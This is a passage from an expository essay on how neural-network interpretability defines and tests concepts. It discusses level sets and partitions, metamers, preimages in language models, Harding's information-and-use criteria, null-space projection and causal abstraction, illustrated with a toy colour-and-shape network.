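A rotation turns directions into other directions, but Wentworth also allows re-encodings that don't, such as polar coordinates, which replace the two numbers with a distance from the origin and an angle. The red cube becomes (1.41, 45°), the red egg (1.41, −45°), the blue cube (1.41, 135°) and the blue egg (1.41, −135°). The red objects now lie between the blue ones, so no direction separates them, and a linear probe for red gets at most three of the four right. The partition by colour remains, because the red objects are the ones with angles between −90° and 90°.

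Wentworth argues that near any single activation, the only property that survives every re-encoding is how many independent numbers the next layer depends on. If the next layer can be computed from a summary of 22 numbers, that remains true however one encodes the original 512. Across all the activations together, some facts about level sets, the sets of inputs that a function sends to the same value, also survive. He illustrates this with functions from the numbers 1 to 5 to themselves. One function sends three of the numbers to one value and two to another, and a second sends four to one value and one to another. Both can be computed from a two-valued summary, but no relabelling of the numbers turns a split of 3 and 2 into a split of 4 and 1. If two functions have level sets of the same sizes, some relabelling always turns one into the other.

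This last result is a problem for the view. If we can relabel the inputs freely, only the sizes of the groups remain. Colour and shape both split the four objects into two pairs, so they would be the same structure. To tell them apart, we have to keep the inputs fixed and re-encode only the layers inside the network.

Wentworth doesn't expect to get most of interpretability this way. He guesses that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of it, and that topology (whether a level set is a line or a loop, for example) would add a little more. This approach leaves out sparsity, which SAEs rely on. If every re-encoding is allowed, one can always find coordinates in which a layer's function is sparse, so finding a sparse description provides no information about the network. He therefore looks for reasons to allow fewer re-encodings, and thinks the most promising approach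 is to exclude those that would change drastically after a small change in the weights.

A commenter on the essay replied that the architecture already favours particular axes, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. In the toy layer, applying a ReLU to the original neurons turns the four objects into (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are all different. Applying it after the rotation turns both blue objects into (0, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them. Rotating a layer can therefore lose information if the ReLU stays where it is.

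Wentworth answered that ReLUs are not enough to pick out a coordinate system if we allow nonlinear re-encodings. That seems right, since we can alter the next layer to undo any reversible re-encoding. But it's less clear why we should allow all of these. A trained network consists of particular layers doing particular arithmetic, and a re-encoding that none of those layers could undo produces a different network with the same behaviour. The argument shows that behaviour alone can't favour one set of directions over another, but it leaves open whether something else can.

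### Finding invariances in image networks

If concepts are partitions, studying them means finding which changes to an input leave φ the same. Such a change is called an invariance. Cadena and colleagues use two kinds of cell in the brain's visual cortex to explain why invariances are easy to miss. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation when the dark bands fall in the right places, while a complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the bands fall. The standard model of a complex cell takes two stripe filters, offset by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares of their responses. If θ is the position of the stripes, the total is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is always 1.

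Real cells are only roughly like this, so one position usually gives a slightly higher response than the others. A researcher who searches for the single most exciting image will get one picture of stripes for either kind of cell and won't see the difference between them.

Cadena and colleagues therefore searched for a batch of images at once. They optimized each image to excite the unit and look natural, and optimized the batch to increase the distance between its two most similar images. They gave distance as much weight as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, the resulting images were at least twice as different from each other as those from an ordinary search, and up to 100 times as different for some units. Units in the same architecture with random weights were much less invariant, so the invariance came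 mostly from training.

One unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the grid's position or angle. Another responded to a circular shape of various colours and sizes in the lower half of its field of view. In the tests of curve detectors, the researchers chose in advance which variations to try, but here a search finds the variations, so it can find invariances that nobody thought of.

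A different approach uses metamers, which are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response. A mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, for example, because it has the same effect on the colour receptors in the eye. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed in 2015 how to construct something similar for networks by inverting a layer, that is, by searching for a new image that reproduces the layer's response to a given one. In 2023, Feather and colleagues used the idea to compare networks with people. Their procedure was:

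1. Show the network a natural image and record the activation a at some layer.
2. Start from a different image, typically noise, with activation a′ at the same layer.
3. Adjust its pixels step by step to reduce ‖a′ − a‖/‖a‖, the relative difference between the two activations.
4. When the activations nearly match, ask people what the new image shows.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of Feather and colleagues, who tested more than a dozen image classifiers with 16 categories of object. People could still make some sense of metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories. The same happened with two speech-recognition networks, where the task was to pick one of 793 words. Of the remedies they tried, adversarial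 training (training on images altered slightly to fool the network) helped most, but none closed the gap.

We should expect networks to have metamers. Suppose φ depends on d input numbers, and r is the rank of its Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output of φ responds to a small change in each input. Xu and colleagues explain that one can then change the input slightly in d − r independent directions without changing φ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and for a single unit r is at most 1, so at least 150,527 directions leave the unit's activation unchanged. But Feather and colleagues discovered that the images a network treats alike can look completely different to people.

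If a concept is a partition of all possible images, these classifiers don't have the human concept of an elephant, however well they classify photographs. If we consider only natural photographs, their partition and ours might agree closely. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to different claims, so anyone reporting that a network has a concept should say which inputs the claim covers.

Some of the strangeness of metamers seems to be specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, therefore searched for images that match a photograph's activations in several networks at once, which means they lie in the overlap of the networks' level sets. The search switched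 networks every ten steps. Late-layer metamers were unrecognisable when generated from a single network, but recognisable when generated from a group of convolutional networks (the older type of image classifier). Groups of adversarially trained vision transformers produced natural-looking images that scored poorly on recognisability, while ordinary vision transformers produced images that neither looked natural nor scored well on recognisability.

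In that study, however, "recognisable" means that classifiers gave the metamer the same label as the original. The work on graph networks has a similar limitation. Xu and colleagues found extreme invariance in several standard designs, and changing the design or the training only partly reduced it. But they used a numerical similarity score to measure how far the metamers had drifted from the originals, because people can't recognise a table of node features by eye.

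Metamers match an entire layer, whereas the Stretch-and-Squeeze method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) preserves only a single unit's activation. The method starts with a reference image that strongly excites the unit. A generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a natural-looking image, and an evolutionary algorithm mutates and selects codes to move the image as far as possible from the reference, as measured at some earlier stage of the network ("stretch"), while keeping the unit's activation close to its original value ("squeeze"). The algorithm needs only the responses and not the weights, so it could in principle work on neurons in a living brain.

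Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50 classifier. In pixel distance, the new images ended up farther from the reference than two photographs in a standard dataset typically are from each other. The units' activations fell by 34% on average. The researchers call this drop minor, and it is smaller than the drop from extreme rotations, shifts and changes of scale, which alter the pixels less. But because the activations fell, the new images are not strictly in the same level set as the reference.

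The results depended heavily on where the distance was measured. Stretching in pixel space mostly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching in a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, while stretching in a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. The unit's level sets are the same in all three cases, but the search explores different parts of them.

This affects conclusions about how closely the network's concepts match human ones. Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. For the adversarially trained network, people did best when the stretching was in pixel space and worse when it was in deeper layers. For an ordinary ResNet50, it was the other way round. Testing only the images that most strongly activate the adversarially trained network's units would have missed this, because people classified those images about as well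 as natural photographs.

### Preimages in language models

Huang and colleagues adapted the approach to transformers. Given an input x_q with activation z_q = f(x_q), they define its ε-preimage as

B = {x : D(f(x), z_q) ≤ ε}

where D is a measure of distance and ε a tolerance. The researcher chooses both. To find members of the set, Huang and colleagues run the model on many inputs and train a second, smaller language model (the decoder) to reconstruct each input from its activation. They then give the decoder the activation they want to understand, add some noise for variety, and collect the inputs it generates. Finally, they run each of these through the original model and check whether it really falls within ε. This last step catches any wrong guesses. It doesn't catch omissions, and if the decoder never produced a certain kind of input, the activation would look more specific than it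 is. In one of their case studies, they listed the possible inputs to check for this.

Their clearest example is a small transformer that they trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, the number of times v appears before the bar. It gets 99.53% of new examples right. Huang and colleagues looked at an input whose target letter, g, appears three times, and sampled the ε-preimage at successive points in the network:

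- Partway through the first layer, the samples all have g as their target, but the count is blurred. Some inputs with four g's are closer to the original than one with three.
- At the end of the first layer, only inputs with exactly three g's remain.
- In the second layer, at the colon, inputs with three c's or three m's also appear. The network has kept the count and mostly discarded the letter.

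At each stage, the method shows which differences between inputs still matter to the network, without anyone having to guess beforehand that the network would be counting. The researchers then tested this explanation by replacing activations along this route with those from an input with a different count, and the answer changed as expected.

They also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For one attention head, the samples all had the same name for the person receiving something. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues had found earlier using several more specialised methods.

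Huang and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, by varying it until they could read coherent concepts from the samples. This is fine for generating hypotheses, which is the method's purpose, but it makes finding a coherent concept weaker evidence than it looks, because they would have adjusted ε further if they hadn't found one.

Requiring exactly equal activations probably wouldn't avoid the choice in a language model. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou and colleagues argue that different prompts lead to different activations. An earlier proof covered only untrained transformers with random weights. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, while activations vary continuously, so two prompts would land on exactly the same point only by coincidence. (Rounding by computers may produce some exact ties, but these would be accidental.) If Nikolaou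 and colleagues are right, every level set of the full activation contains a single prompt, as in the last row of the earlier table. This partition would be the same for nearly every language model, so it can't tell us which concepts any of them has.

Replacing the activation with its dot product along one direction wouldn't help much, because dot products vary continuously too. But some quantities have exactly the same value for many inputs. A ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so most tokens have a value of exactly zero on the Arabic-script latent. Many prompts also share the same most likely next word.

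For everything else one needs a tolerance, which causes two problems. The first is that closeness isn't an equivalence relation. If three inputs have readings of 0, 0.08 and 0.16 and the tolerance is 0.1, the first two are alike and so are the last two, but the first and third are not. This gives overlapping neighbourhoods, which strictly speaking are not a partition.

Another problem is that distances depend on coordinates. If we shrink the toy layer's shape neuron to a hundredth of its size and make the last layer multiply it by 100 to compensate, the network behaves as before. But under the measure that Huang and colleagues used for the counting task, distance divided by the length of the original activation, the distance between the red cube and the red egg falls from 1.41 to 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.1, the ε-preimage of the red cube's activation used to contain only the red cube,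 and now it contains both red objects. An analyst would conclude that the layer had lost the shape, although the network still gets the shape right every time. Huang and colleagues justify using distance by arguing that later layers can read large differences more easily than tiny ones. That is plausible for trained networks, but it depends on how particular networks work, and relying on it gives up the independence from coordinates that made level sets attractive.

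Grouping inputs by their effect on the rest of the network avoids this second problem. The measurement then includes the last layer's extra factor of 100, and the red cube and the red egg stay in separate groups.

### Definitions from interactions and symmetries

Some definitions never look inside the network at all, so re-encoding a layer can't affect them. Li and Zhang proposed one in 2023, borrowing a formula from game theory. They treat a set S of input variables as a concept if the variables have a joint effect on the output beyond their separate effects. Let v(T) be the output when the network can see only the variables in T and a neutral value replaces the rest. The interaction is

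I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

For two variables this is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither).

For the toy network's red cube, we use 0 as the neutral value for colour and shape. The score for "rube" is colour + shape, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. By this measure, the network responds to redness and to cubeness but has no further concept of a red cube. Now suppose we instead measure the chance that the network outputs "rube", with ties broken at random. The chance is 1 when both properties are visible, ½ when only one is (two words tie), and ¼ when neither is. The interaction is then 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = ¼, so there is a red-cube concept, even though nothing inside the network has changed. Anyone making a claim about interaction concepts therefore has to specify which output and which neutral value they use.

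Two proposals from 2026 define interpretability itself through symmetries, meaning changes that leave some property the same. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start from a user with a vocabulary of concepts. Let c(z) be the list of concept scores for an object z, and f(z) the model's output. One of their three conditions is that, for every small change g,

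if c(g·z) = c(z), then f(g·z) = f(z).

Turning an apple upside down doesn't make it less round, so a model that recognises apples by their roundness should give the same answer either way. In terms of level sets, the output must be constant on any set of inputs where all the concepts are constant. Equivalently, the output must depend on the input only through the concepts.

They turn the condition into a measure that is 0 when the output changes only in directions in which the concepts also change. In the toy network, the score for "rube" changes fastest along (1, 1)/√2. If the user's concepts are colour and shape, they cover this direction and the measure is 0. If colour is the user's only concept, the measure is 1 − (1/√2)² = ½, so colour accounts for half of the score's sensitivity.

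The other conditions are simplicity and agreement with the user. For simplicity, the model's concepts must combine in ways the user can follow. For the model to agree with the user about a concept such as size, any change that raises the user's score must also raise the model's. This agreement condition compares order instead of sameness, which works better for graded concepts, because grouping apples by exact size doesn't tell us which apples are bigger.

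The second proposal, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), explicitly defines a concept as a set of objects paired with a set of descriptions. The objects are exactly those that fit all the descriptions, and the descriptions are exactly those that fit all the objects. In the toy world, "red" goes with the red cube and the red egg. If "not blue" is also in the vocabulary, it fits the same two objects, so the pair must include both descriptions, and "red" and "not blue" are one concept. Adding a green cube would make them separate concepts, because "not blue" would fit it and "red" would not.

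Both proposals mainly define when a model is interpretable to somebody, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* also describes how to build such models. Neither provides a way to determine which concepts an existing network has, though the measure above can show that a list of concepts is incomplete.

### Concepts as abilities

A philosophical argument also supports identifying concepts by how a system sorts things. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, associates having a concept with having certain abilities, so we can ask whether a network has concepts without settling whether it has a mind. He draws an analogy with colour words. Speakers of different languages divide the same colour chips into different groups, some more finely than others, and these groups are their colour concepts. A hidden layer might similarly divide activation patterns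 into clusters, each corresponding to a concept.

Räz thinks that having a concept involves more than sorting inputs correctly. He uses Frege's distinction between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its meaning. Part of the meaning of "cat" is that cats are animals and usually have fur and four legs. A network that sorts cats perfectly has the extension, but to have any of the meaning it must also represent some of these connections between concepts. He thinks there is evidence that networks do learn some of them.

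Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more cautious. He draws on Newen and Bartels, who require more of a concept than grouping similar-looking stimuli, such as classing everything with a beak as a bird. On their account, having the concept of a colour also requires a contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours. One must also be able to represent a property when it is not present. Their main example is Alex, a parrot who could say whether two objects had the same colour, shape or material, even when the colours were new to the test.

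The toy network does surprisingly well by the first of these standards, since it freely combines its two colours and two shapes. But it can't represent red unless its input contains a red object, and it has no sensible response to a new colour.

For systems like this, Boge proposes the term "functional concept proxy". Something inside a network is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as the concept in those tasks but not in some others. He accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for *person*, but its designers put it there, whereas deep networks develop their own. He also thinks networks may develop proxies for properties that no human has a concept of yet, which could explain their success on scientific data that researchers don't understand.

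Level sets can provide good evidence that a network has a proxy for a concept, because sorting the same inputs the same way as a person is part of playing the same role. On Boge's account, failures outside the usual tasks distinguish a proxy from the concept itself, and metamers are such failures. But if he is right, finding a partition doesn't yet show that the network has the concept.

### Properties that a partition can't separate

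A partition of the test images can fail to distinguish between two concepts. Räz points out that where we see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If every shiny tube in the test images is a plane, the two properties pick out the same images, and we can't tell from the groups which one the network detects. Räz connects this with Quine's argument that examples never fully settle what a word refers to. In practice, researchers can reduce much of this ambiguity by generating pictures of shiny tubes that aren't planes. Search methods such as Stretch-and-Squeeze may also produce revealing cases without researchers having to specify what to look for.

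New inputs can't separate every pair of properties, though. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles. A network that detects one of these properties sorts all triangles the same way as a network that detects the other, so on the partition view they have the same concept. Someone who thinks the concepts differ has to point to something besides sorting, such as each concept's links to other concepts (length or angle) or the steps each network takes to get its answer.

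A partition of inputs doesn't include the steps a network uses to produce it. One network might recognise red objects by averaging the colours of the pixels, while another looks the pictures up in a memorised table. Their partitions are identical on the memorised pictures. A new picture would probably expose the second network, but two networks could agree on every possible input and still work differently. Defenders of the view can reasonably count this as an advantage, since we say that two people share the concept of red even though their brains differ. The partition is what matters for predicting which inputs a network will confuse, but the mechanism also matters for editing the network or predicting what further training will do to it. On a strict partition view, the evidence from the curve detectors' incoming weights would be irrelevant once one knew how the neurons responded to every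 image.

The most serious difficulty is that there are too many partitions. Four objects can be divided into groups in 15 ways, and since the toy layer gives each object a different activation, one can define a φ on that layer for each partition. Three of the partitions split the objects into two pairs. One does so by colour and another by shape. The third puts the red cube with the blue egg and the red egg with the blue cube, which corresponds to multiplying the colour neuron by the shape neuron. All 15 partitions stay the same under the rotation and the change to polar coordinates, so the argument from coordinates supports this third pairing as much as it supports colour.

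Yet it would be strange to report that the network has a concept covering red cubes and blue eggs, because the last layer computes each word's score by adding a term for colour and a term for shape. It never multiplies the two terms, so none of the four scores contains a term that groups red cubes with blue eggs.

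## The view that a concept must be information the model uses

The toy network's last layer never uses the grouping of red cubes and blue eggs, which seems a good reason to deny that the network has a concept for it. On a third view, a network has a concept only if it uses the relevant information. To have the concept red, some part of the network must carry information about whether the object is red, and the rest of the network must rely on that information to produce its answers.

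Harding (2023) develops this view in detail in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She takes conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into experiments on language models.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding starts with a system performing a task. A task is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She cuts the system in two at some layer. The upstream system turns an input into an activation, and the downstream system turns that activation into an output. If we cut the toy network at its middle layer, the upstream system is everything that turns the picture into two numbers, and the downstream system is the last layer.

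Her candidate vehicle is the pattern of activations, meaning the whole set that the task's inputs produce. A single activation carries no information on its own. If the colour neuron were +1 for every picture, a reading of +1 wouldn't help anyone tell red objects from blue ones. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
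- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The last criterion is included because we want representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher suggests BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT represents a word's part of speech and can represent it incorrectly.

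Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, because different theories would specify them differently. But she thinks language model researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments.

The test for information is a probe that succeeds on inputs outside its training data. Formally, the information that activations h carry about a property Z is

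I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) measures the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activation, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the objects are red, H(Z) is 1 bit, and in the toy network H(Z | h) is 0. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the information is there. A high loss proves much less, since a better probe might exist.

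### Changing one property and leaving the rest alone

To test for use, Harding asks what would happen if an activation carried less information about the property but stayed otherwise the same. Nobody knows how the downstream system reads the property, so she uses probes as stand-ins. A probe is a plausible stand-in if it is accurate and works in a way that the downstream system could. Two constraints she considers are that the probe should be linear and that it should be no larger than necessary. She then defines three interventions by their effects on these probes:

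| Intervention | Effect on probes for the property | What to look for in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Their predictions become less certain | If it gets worse, the system was using the information |
| Modify | Their predictions move towards a value the researcher chooses | It should change as the proposed explanation predicts |
| Correct | Their predictions move towards the true value | If it improves, the activation was misrepresenting the property |

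All three must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition.

The output also has to change in an expected way. Suppose a model continuing "The man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating the subject's number moves both to 50%, that is good evidence that the model was using number. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with number. Overwriting the toy network's colour neuron with 0 passes this test, because the network loses the colour but keeps the shape.

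The control condition only covers properties that a plausible probe could detect. If it covered every other property, it would seem impossible to meet. Flipping a red cube's colour neuron, for example, keeps the shape but moves the object out of the group containing red cubes and blue eggs. The toy network's last layer computes its scores linearly, so the probes that stand in for it should be linear too, and no linear probe can separate red cubes and blue eggs from the other two objects. The last layer therefore can't use that grouping, and the intervention doesn't need to preserve it. The partition view couldn't provide this reason to prefer colour to the odd grouping.

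But it depends on knowing how the downstream system reads its input. When that system is a stack of nonlinear layers, it is much less clear which probes to use, and Harding regards the general question as open. Researchers also can't train a probe for every property. She suggests choosing properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the model's behaviour, and including more rather than fewer, because training another probe doesn't require running the model again. If two properties are so entangled that nobody can change one without changing the other, she accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

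### Why null-space projection removes too much

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), published by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues in 2020, is a common way to remove a concept. Researchers train a linear probe for the concept and delete the part of every activation that the probe responds to. They then train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until linear probes can no longer detect the concept.

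The toy network shows what can go wrong. Suppose most red objects in the probe's training data are cubes and most blue ones are eggs, and the first probe learns w = (1, 0.5). It sorts the colours perfectly but also responds to shape. Deleting this direction gives:

| Object | Before | After one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| red cube | (+1, +1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| red egg | (+1, −1) | (0.6, −1.2) |
| blue cube | (−1, +1) | (−0.6, 1.2) |
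| blue egg | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) |

The four activations now lie on one line through the origin. Red cubes and blue eggs, the common objects, are on opposite sides of zero, so a second probe still gets most colours right. Deleting the second probe's direction too leaves every activation at (0, 0), so all four words tie and the network has lost shape along with colour.

INLP would have deleted both colour and shape even if it had started with w = (1, 0). Deleting that direction leaves only the shape, which still predicts the colour of most objects in this training data, so a second probe would have used it. If the data had contained all four kinds of object equally often, INLP could have stopped after deleting (1, 0). The network would then have produced a word for the right shape every time and guessed the colour, so it would have been right half the time instead of a quarter. Someone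 who looked only at accuracy after the two deletions would therefore attribute the whole drop to losing colour, when part of it came from losing shape.

Harding's objection to INLP is a general version of this. Deleting the directions for one property disturbs a linear probe for another whenever the directions overlap, which is unavoidable once there are more properties than dimensions. INLP also removes more than necessary, because an ablate intervention only has to make probes less certain, while INLP leaves linear probes no information about the property. It can also remove too little. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property afterwards.

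Harding still thinks INLP can provide coarse evidence of use. As an alternative, she proposes adjusting the activation by gradient descent. One term of the loss pushes the concept probe's prediction towards a target, and other terms penalise changes to the predictions of probes for properties one wants to keep. Whether this works well enough in practice is an empirical question.

### A red egg under blue light

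Suppose we show the toy network a red egg under blue light. Hardly any red light reaches the camera, so the upstream layers set the colour neuron to −1, and the network outputs "blegg". A correct intervention sets the colour neuron to +1 and leaves the shape neuron alone, which changes the output to "regg". The output has improved in the expected way, since only the colour part of the word changed. By Harding's test, the original activation misrepresented the egg's colour. If the colour neuron had been 0, the activation would have failed to represent the colour rather than misrepresented it.

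However, one could argue that the neuron's response was accurate, because the light reaching the camera really was blue and perhaps that is what the neuron represents. Philosophers who tie a state's content to its function disagree about cases like this. Some, including Karen Neander, emphasise the mechanism that produces the state and what that mechanism is supposed to respond to. The upstream layers responded to the incoming light as they always do, so on this approach it's natural to say that there was no error. Harding notes that defenders of one of Neander's early theories would usually deny that an unhelpful environment can cause misrepresentation.

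Others, including Ruth Millikan, emphasise the consumer, which is the part of the system that uses the state. The last layer uses the colour neuron to choose between "regg" and "blegg", and it can choose correctly only if the neuron matches the colour of the egg itself. On this approach, the activation misrepresented the egg.

Harding wants her tests to be useful to both sides. She illustrates the criteria with varitel semantics, a theory Nicholas Shea set out in 2018. It starts from a system's task functions, which are robust behaviours that selection or learning has stabilised. In this theory, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, meaning it correlates with it, and this correlation helps explain how the system performs a task function.

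On Shea's account, whether the toy network made an error depends on how it was trained. If training rewarded "regg" for red eggs in every kind of light, the network's task is to name the colours of objects, and "blegg" is an error. If every training picture showed objects in white light, training never separated the colour of an egg from the colour of the light coming off it. It's then less clear that the network misrepresented the egg's colour rather than correctly representing the light's.

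A language model's task is even harder to determine, because the model goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and a prompt can set it a task that nobody trained it for. Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify the task. This is sensible for running experiments, but it makes representation relative to the task. Two researchers who agree about everything inside the network could give opposite verdicts on the blue-lit egg if they specify different tasks.

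### Holding the concept fixed

Neuroscientists have similar problems working out what a group of brain cells represents. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence into four dimensions. They write s for the concept of interest, n for some other property, and r for the neural response.

- Sensitivity, I(s; r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the response removes.
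- Specificity, I(s; r)/H(r), is the share of the response's variation that the concept explains.
- Invariance, 1 − I(n; r | s)/H(r | s), measures how little the response depends on the other property once the concept is held fixed.
- Functionality is whether later processing uses the response. One can test it by intervening, as Salzman and colleagues did in 1990 when they stimulated cells tuned to one direction of motion and biased monkeys' reports towards that direction.

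The condition "once the concept is held fixed" matters because concepts correlate with each other. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, if ripe apples tend to be red, cells that represent ripeness will respond more to red apples than to green ones, so this difference isn't evidence against their representing ripeness. The right test is whether they respond differently to red and green apples that are equally ripe.

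Suppose half of the objects in the toy network's pictures are red, and half of the pictures, regardless of the object, have blue light that makes everything look blue. The colour neuron is then +1 only for red objects in white light. Its sensitivity to the object's colour is 0.31 and its specificity is 0.38. Its invariance to the light is 0, because the light explains all of the variation that remains once we fix the object's colour.

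If only 1% of the pictures have blue light, the sensitivity rises to 0.96, but the invariance is still 0 because the light accounts for all the variation that the object's colour doesn't. The invariance can therefore be 0 whether the problem is rare or common, so it helps to also report how much variation the object's colour leaves unexplained.

Invariance is also evidence about what the neuron represents. Zeki found in 1980 that some cells respond to the colour of a surface in the same way even when the surrounding light changes. Such a cell is a much better candidate for representing surface colour than the toy network's neuron, whose response changes with the light. Evidence like this can show how much Neander's and Millikan's approaches would differ in their answers about a given system, but it can't settle the dispute between them.

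The first three dimensions can't establish that the model uses a concept. Suppose the toy layer had an extra neuron equal to colour multiplied by shape, and the last layer ignored it. The neuron's sensitivity to colour alone and to shape alone would be 0, but its sensitivity and specificity to the grouping of red cubes with blue eggs would both be 1. Only functionality would show that the model doesn't use the neuron.

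### Causal abstraction

Harding's tests apply to one property at a time. Causal abstraction instead tests a whole explanation, written as a simple algorithm, by checking whether interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects. For the toy network, the algorithm has two variables, Colour and Shape, and looks up the word for each combination.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define the relation as follows. Let L be the network and H the algorithm, and let τ translate the network's values into the algorithm's. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention i that sets part of the network to particular values,

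τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

In practice, researchers use interchange interventions. For example, we can run the toy network on a blue egg, whose activation is (−1, −1), and replace its colour value with the one from a red cube. This gives (+1, −1), and the network outputs "regg". The algorithm predicts the same word when we set Colour to red and leave Shape as egg. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. The toy network has four objects, so there are 16 ordered pairs, and swapping the colour neuron's value produces the predicted word for all 16.

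An algorithm can score badly on this test because the researcher looked in the wrong place. For example, the algorithm for our toy network describes it equally well after we rotate the layer by 45 degrees. In the rotated layer, the blue egg's activation is (−1.41, 0) and the red cube's is (1.41, 0). If we guess that the first neuron is Colour and copy its value from the red cube to the blue egg, we get (1.41, 0), which is the red cube's activation, so the network outputs "rube" instead of "regg". Only the four swaps between an object and itself reliably give the predicted word, and the average IIA is 44% if the network breaks ties at random.

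Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns the rotation. Geiger and colleagues' procedure is:

1. Choose an algorithm and a layer, and use the algorithm to work out the correct output for many swaps.
2. Rotate the activations of both inputs with a matrix R, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's.
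4. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, without changing the network's weights.

For a base input, which receives the new value, and a source input, which provides it, the second step computes

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

where P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and P₀ keeps the others. In the rotated toy layer, DAS should find the direction (1, 1). Swapping along it turns the blue egg's activation into (0, 1.41), which is the red egg's, and the output is "regg". The researcher still has to choose how many coordinates to give each variable, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too.

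Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that they had trained to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair does. In a first layer with 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for this algorithm, while the best alignment that used the neurons without rotating them reached 73%. An algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data that DAS trained on.

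They then checked whether the coordinates for "the first pair matches" in fact stored the objects' identities. Using a second rotation restricted to those coordinates, they couldn't find the identity of the first object. This makes it more plausible that the network had computed a relation between the objects at that point.

The same check changed the conclusion of their other experiment. They took a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates with an IIA of 100% for whether one word entails the other. But a second rotation could split these coordinates into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words swaps the relation as well, so the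 causal test couldn't tell the concept from its ingredients. (They also found that DAS could raise the IIA of an untrained network if its hidden layer was large enough, which is one of several reasons for caution about causal tests.)

### Which algorithm counts

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this work to Harding's criteria. They suggest that a variable gets its content from its place in the algorithm, given what the inputs and outputs mean, and that the corresponding part of the network inherits this content. For example, if the inputs are two faces, and a variable records whether their expressions are the same and the rest of the algorithm uses it that way, the variable represents that the faces have the same expression.

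Misrepresentation is harder for this view to explain. In the algorithm where Colour is the object's own colour, the red egg under blue light should produce "regg". The network outputs "blegg", so it implements this algorithm only approximately. We could write a second algorithm whose variable is true when the object is red and the light isn't blue. This algorithm matches the network perfectly, but under it the network never misrepresents anything.

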